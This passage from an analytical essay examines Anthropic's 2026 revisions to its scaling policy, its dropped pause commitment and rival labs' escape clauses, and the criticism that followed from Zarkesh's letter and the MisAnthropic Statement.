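Four smaller revisions followed version 3.0. In early April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause even in situations the appendix did not cover. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In May, it rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons so that a model had to be able to stand in for a scarce expert to meet it, rather than just help a team significantly. But the same revision also counted weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, while the old wording counted only far more damaging ones. In July, it limited access to the completely unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had been entitled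 to see them.

The threshold for automated research was the hardest to define. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year, so the combined increase is ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

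Anthropic reached this point sooner than it had probably expected when it wrote the old policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share prospectus of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that that model probably did not meet it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

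Under the old policy, this determination would probably have obliged Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed thieves, pause, or openly invoke an exception. The new policy did not require an automatic stop. Anthropic had therefore withdrawn its promise less than nine months before keeping it would have become very difficult. It openly explained in February that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

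### Anthropic's verdict and Karnofsky's defence

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it judged that the original policy had pushed its staff to build stronger safeguards, particularly filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible at reasonable cost. It also counted the policy's influence on rivals and on laws in California, New York and Europe as a success.

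Anthropic mainly cites frameworks, and laws that require them, as evidence of that influence. The only change it mentions in rivals' safeguards is that "some companies", which it does not name, use similar biological-weapons filters. It does not say that any competitor matched its promise to pause.

Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models existed by the time such trials ended. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic could not meet the most demanding security standards alone. RAND considers its highest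 security level impossible at present without help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, published a longer defence on the same day. He wrote that these policies were meant to get companies working urgently on safeguards, try out rules that governments could later impose, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He had found that targets help when they are ambitious but achievable. The goal of making Claude resist attempts to extract dangerous biological information, for example, had brought together teams with different priorities. But nobody saw how to reach the highest security levels in time without stopping development, perhaps for years.

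Unreachable targets could also distort the company's judgement. GovAI describes a perverse incentive in which Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring very demanding requirements or a pause. An honest report that a model is dangerous may be more valuable than a strict rule that discourages such reports.

Karnofsky had also changed his mind about how a race to the top works. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies, and the text to improve their behaviour. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do useful things in the spirit of a policy, and other companies to match what they do. This fits the record of safety frameworks, where most later adopters copied the document but left out the hardest parts.

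The defence is less convincing on what Anthropic had led people to believe. Karnofsky regretted that the first policy had given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments. GovAI found that many people had taken the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. So some of the credit Anthropic received in 2023 for setting an example was for a firmer promise than its leaders now think it should have made.

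### Escape clauses

Three leading labs eventually adopted the kind of escape clause that METR had suggested in September 2023, on different terms.

| Date | Developer | When it might relax its safeguards | What it would do first or as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe | Not specified in detail |
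| October 2024 | Anthropic | If another developer has passed, or will soon pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | If other developers don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it adds little risk |

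Anthropic loosened its policy first, widening a narrow exception into a general one in the second version. Google DeepMind followed about four months later and OpenAI after six. Judging by dates alone, the loosening spread about as fast as the first safety frameworks had, which reached OpenAI in three months and DeepMind in eight.

As with the frameworks, the dates are weak evidence of copying. All three companies could have taken the idea of an escape clause from METR, and all faced the same competition. A company also needs less persuading to give itself more freedom than to give some up, so it could have added the clause without an example to follow. Still, critics find it harder to single out a company for doing what the lab best known for safety has already done.

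Anthropic may have followed a rival in 2026. A year before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, DeepMind had written that some of its own safeguards were recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do little good unless everyone adopted them. Anthropic used the same reasoning to separate its company plans from its industry recommendations. It did not credit DeepMind, but the argument is common enough that Anthropic could have reached it independently.

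### What rivals did after February 2026

GovAI's authors hoped other companies would adopt risk reports and roadmaps, but feared they would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, warned of a worse possibility, a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and the faster pace gives companies reason to loosen them again.

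There is little firm evidence for either the hope or the fear. By the summer, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. But DeepMind had added its escape clause a year before Anthropic published version 3.0, and OpenAI had added its own ten months before, so neither could have been reacting to it.

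The rest of the institute's findings don't suggest that rivals simply followed Anthropic in loosening their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used a range of outside testers. In the overall ranking, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The evidence ended in early June, barely three months after Anthropic's change, which may have been too soon for rivals to rewrite their policies.

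There is also no clear case of a rival adopting regular public risk reports like Anthropic's. GovAI points out that the contents overlap with what California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already require companies to tell officials, so other large developers have to gather much of the same information. Publishing it would take them little extra work, but it would reveal their weaknesses to competitors and critics.

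### Zarkesh's argument against needing to lead

On 26 November 2026, Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months earlier, published an open letter titled *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh (2026) accepts that Anthropic's leaders sincerely want to do good, but argues that their sincerity is part of the problem.

The argument starts from the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to handle powerful AI well. Anyone who believes this has a strong moral reason to keep Anthropic ahead, so leading becomes close to a duty as well as a commercial aim.

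That duty makes concessions on safety easier to justify, because any precaution that might make Anthropic lose its position also seems to endanger the world. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh counts the withdrawn promise to pause among the concessions.

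If Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that nobody else can be trusted to lead, it has a reason to keep distrusting its rivals. The more charitably its staff see OpenAI, the harder it becomes to defend racing against it. Zarkesh thinks this applies to individuals too, since people who took a job to do good find it very uncomfortable to consider that the job may be doing harm.

Distrust of this kind would weaken the influence a lab is supposed to gain by leading. Labs can agree to slow down only if each believes the others will honor the intent of the agreement, because even outside evaluators will face ambiguous cases. Zarkesh believes Anthropic's hostility toward competitors and China has already held back cooperation, and worries that the company will always find a respectable objection to any plan that would make it give up its lead.

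This is one former employee's reading of colleagues' motives, and it is hard to test. The same reasoning could mislead employees of any lab if they think well of it. But another researcher, Jacob Coxon, has made a complaint similar to Zarkesh's. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, was resigning from Anthropic because he thought both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

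Later events only partly support the letter. Zarkesh had called OpenAI's publication of its training losses an olive branch, offered with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Anthropic published its own figures eight days after the letter appeared, which a company incapable of trusting its rival would not have done. But Anthropic also objected to OpenAI's proposed limit on those losses. The objections were reasonable, and others had made similar ones, but Zarkesh's point was that sound arguments can be hard to tell apart from competitive interest, even for people inside the company.

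Zarkesh also believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers models to copy, and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. The letter doesn't include an estimate of how much Anthropic accelerated it, which would matter more than almost anything else in deciding whether leading is worthwhile.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

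A week before the letter, on 18 November, a much larger group published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which directly attacks Anthropic's reputation for safety. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its safety branding to win over investors and employees, and has weakened its pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

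The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and timed it for the day before Anthropic's stock market flotation. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree on AI. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers, and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

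Some of the signatories had reasons of their own to oppose Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and several others promote open models, which Anthropic has described as dangerous in some cases. But other signatories had spent years checking what AI companies do about safety. Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project, which gave Anthropic the highest mark of any company for keeping its Seoul promises. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre lead the Future of Life Institute, whose panel gave Anthropic's safety framework the best grade in its index. They could rate Anthropic above other companies and still think it was not careful enough.

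The charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is partly unfair. Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length. The escape clause of October 2024 was in a footnote, so "quietly" describes that change better.

Whether or not the statement is fair, it could reduce Anthropic's influence. Amodei says Anthropic changes other companies when job candidates choose it for its responsible practices and tell its rivals so. If concessions made to stay ahead lead enough candidates to stop believing in those practices, Anthropic could lose this way of influencing its rivals even if it had the best model in the world.

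### Costly choices and promises nobody shares

Anthropic's defenders can point to what it has done since loosening its policy. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to act on its mission. The Mythos delay and the embedded evaluators are two examples. The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

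Press accounts differed on what Anthropic had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training, as Amodei did. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for delaying training and for moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

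A six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice when a model holds first place for a median of seven weeks. The delay also supports Karnofsky's view that a company's written commitments are a poor guide to its behaviour. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to stop training if security was inadequate. Nine months after abandoning that promise, it delayed a training run partly to improve its security. But Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the MisAnthropic Statement and eight days after OpenAI published its losses, so outside pressure may have influenced the decision to delay, or at least the decision to publicise it.

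Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's record is mixed: it made some sacrifices, failed to make others, and in some cases was forced to act by events. His main objection is that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top on safety, and draws its rivals into both. He considers the safety standards in the race to the top far too low to make up for the speed, and adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can run that race without winning the one to superintelligence. He also thinks job candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them, and so mislead the companies they turn down.

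The other reply is that a promise to pause is futile if no rival makes the same promise. Karnofsky argued that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In the political climate of early 2026, he argued, a pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its competitors raise money and hire. He also argued for leading, because the company winning a race is the most credible one to propose a draw. That may be true of negotiations, but the first detailed proposal for a shared limit came in November from OpenAI, which was roughly level with Anthropic.

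A lab that pauses alone does little to prevent misuse while another company offers a capable model with weak safeguards, but it removes the risk of losing control of its own next model. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause is futile is therefore much stronger for misuse than for accidents, though version 3.0 applies it to both.

The futility argument also counts against the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic published its promise to pause in September 2023 and kept it for 29 months. It spent the last year of that time at or near the frontier, but it did not persuade its main rivals to make and keep an equally firm promise. If Anthropic was right that they would not follow, then its position was not enough to spread the practice that would have restrained them most.

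A delay decided case by case may spread even less easily than a promise. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That leaves the decision to Anthropic's own judgement. A competitor could copy the six-week delay, but it would have no published standard for deciding when to stop or when it was safe to start again.
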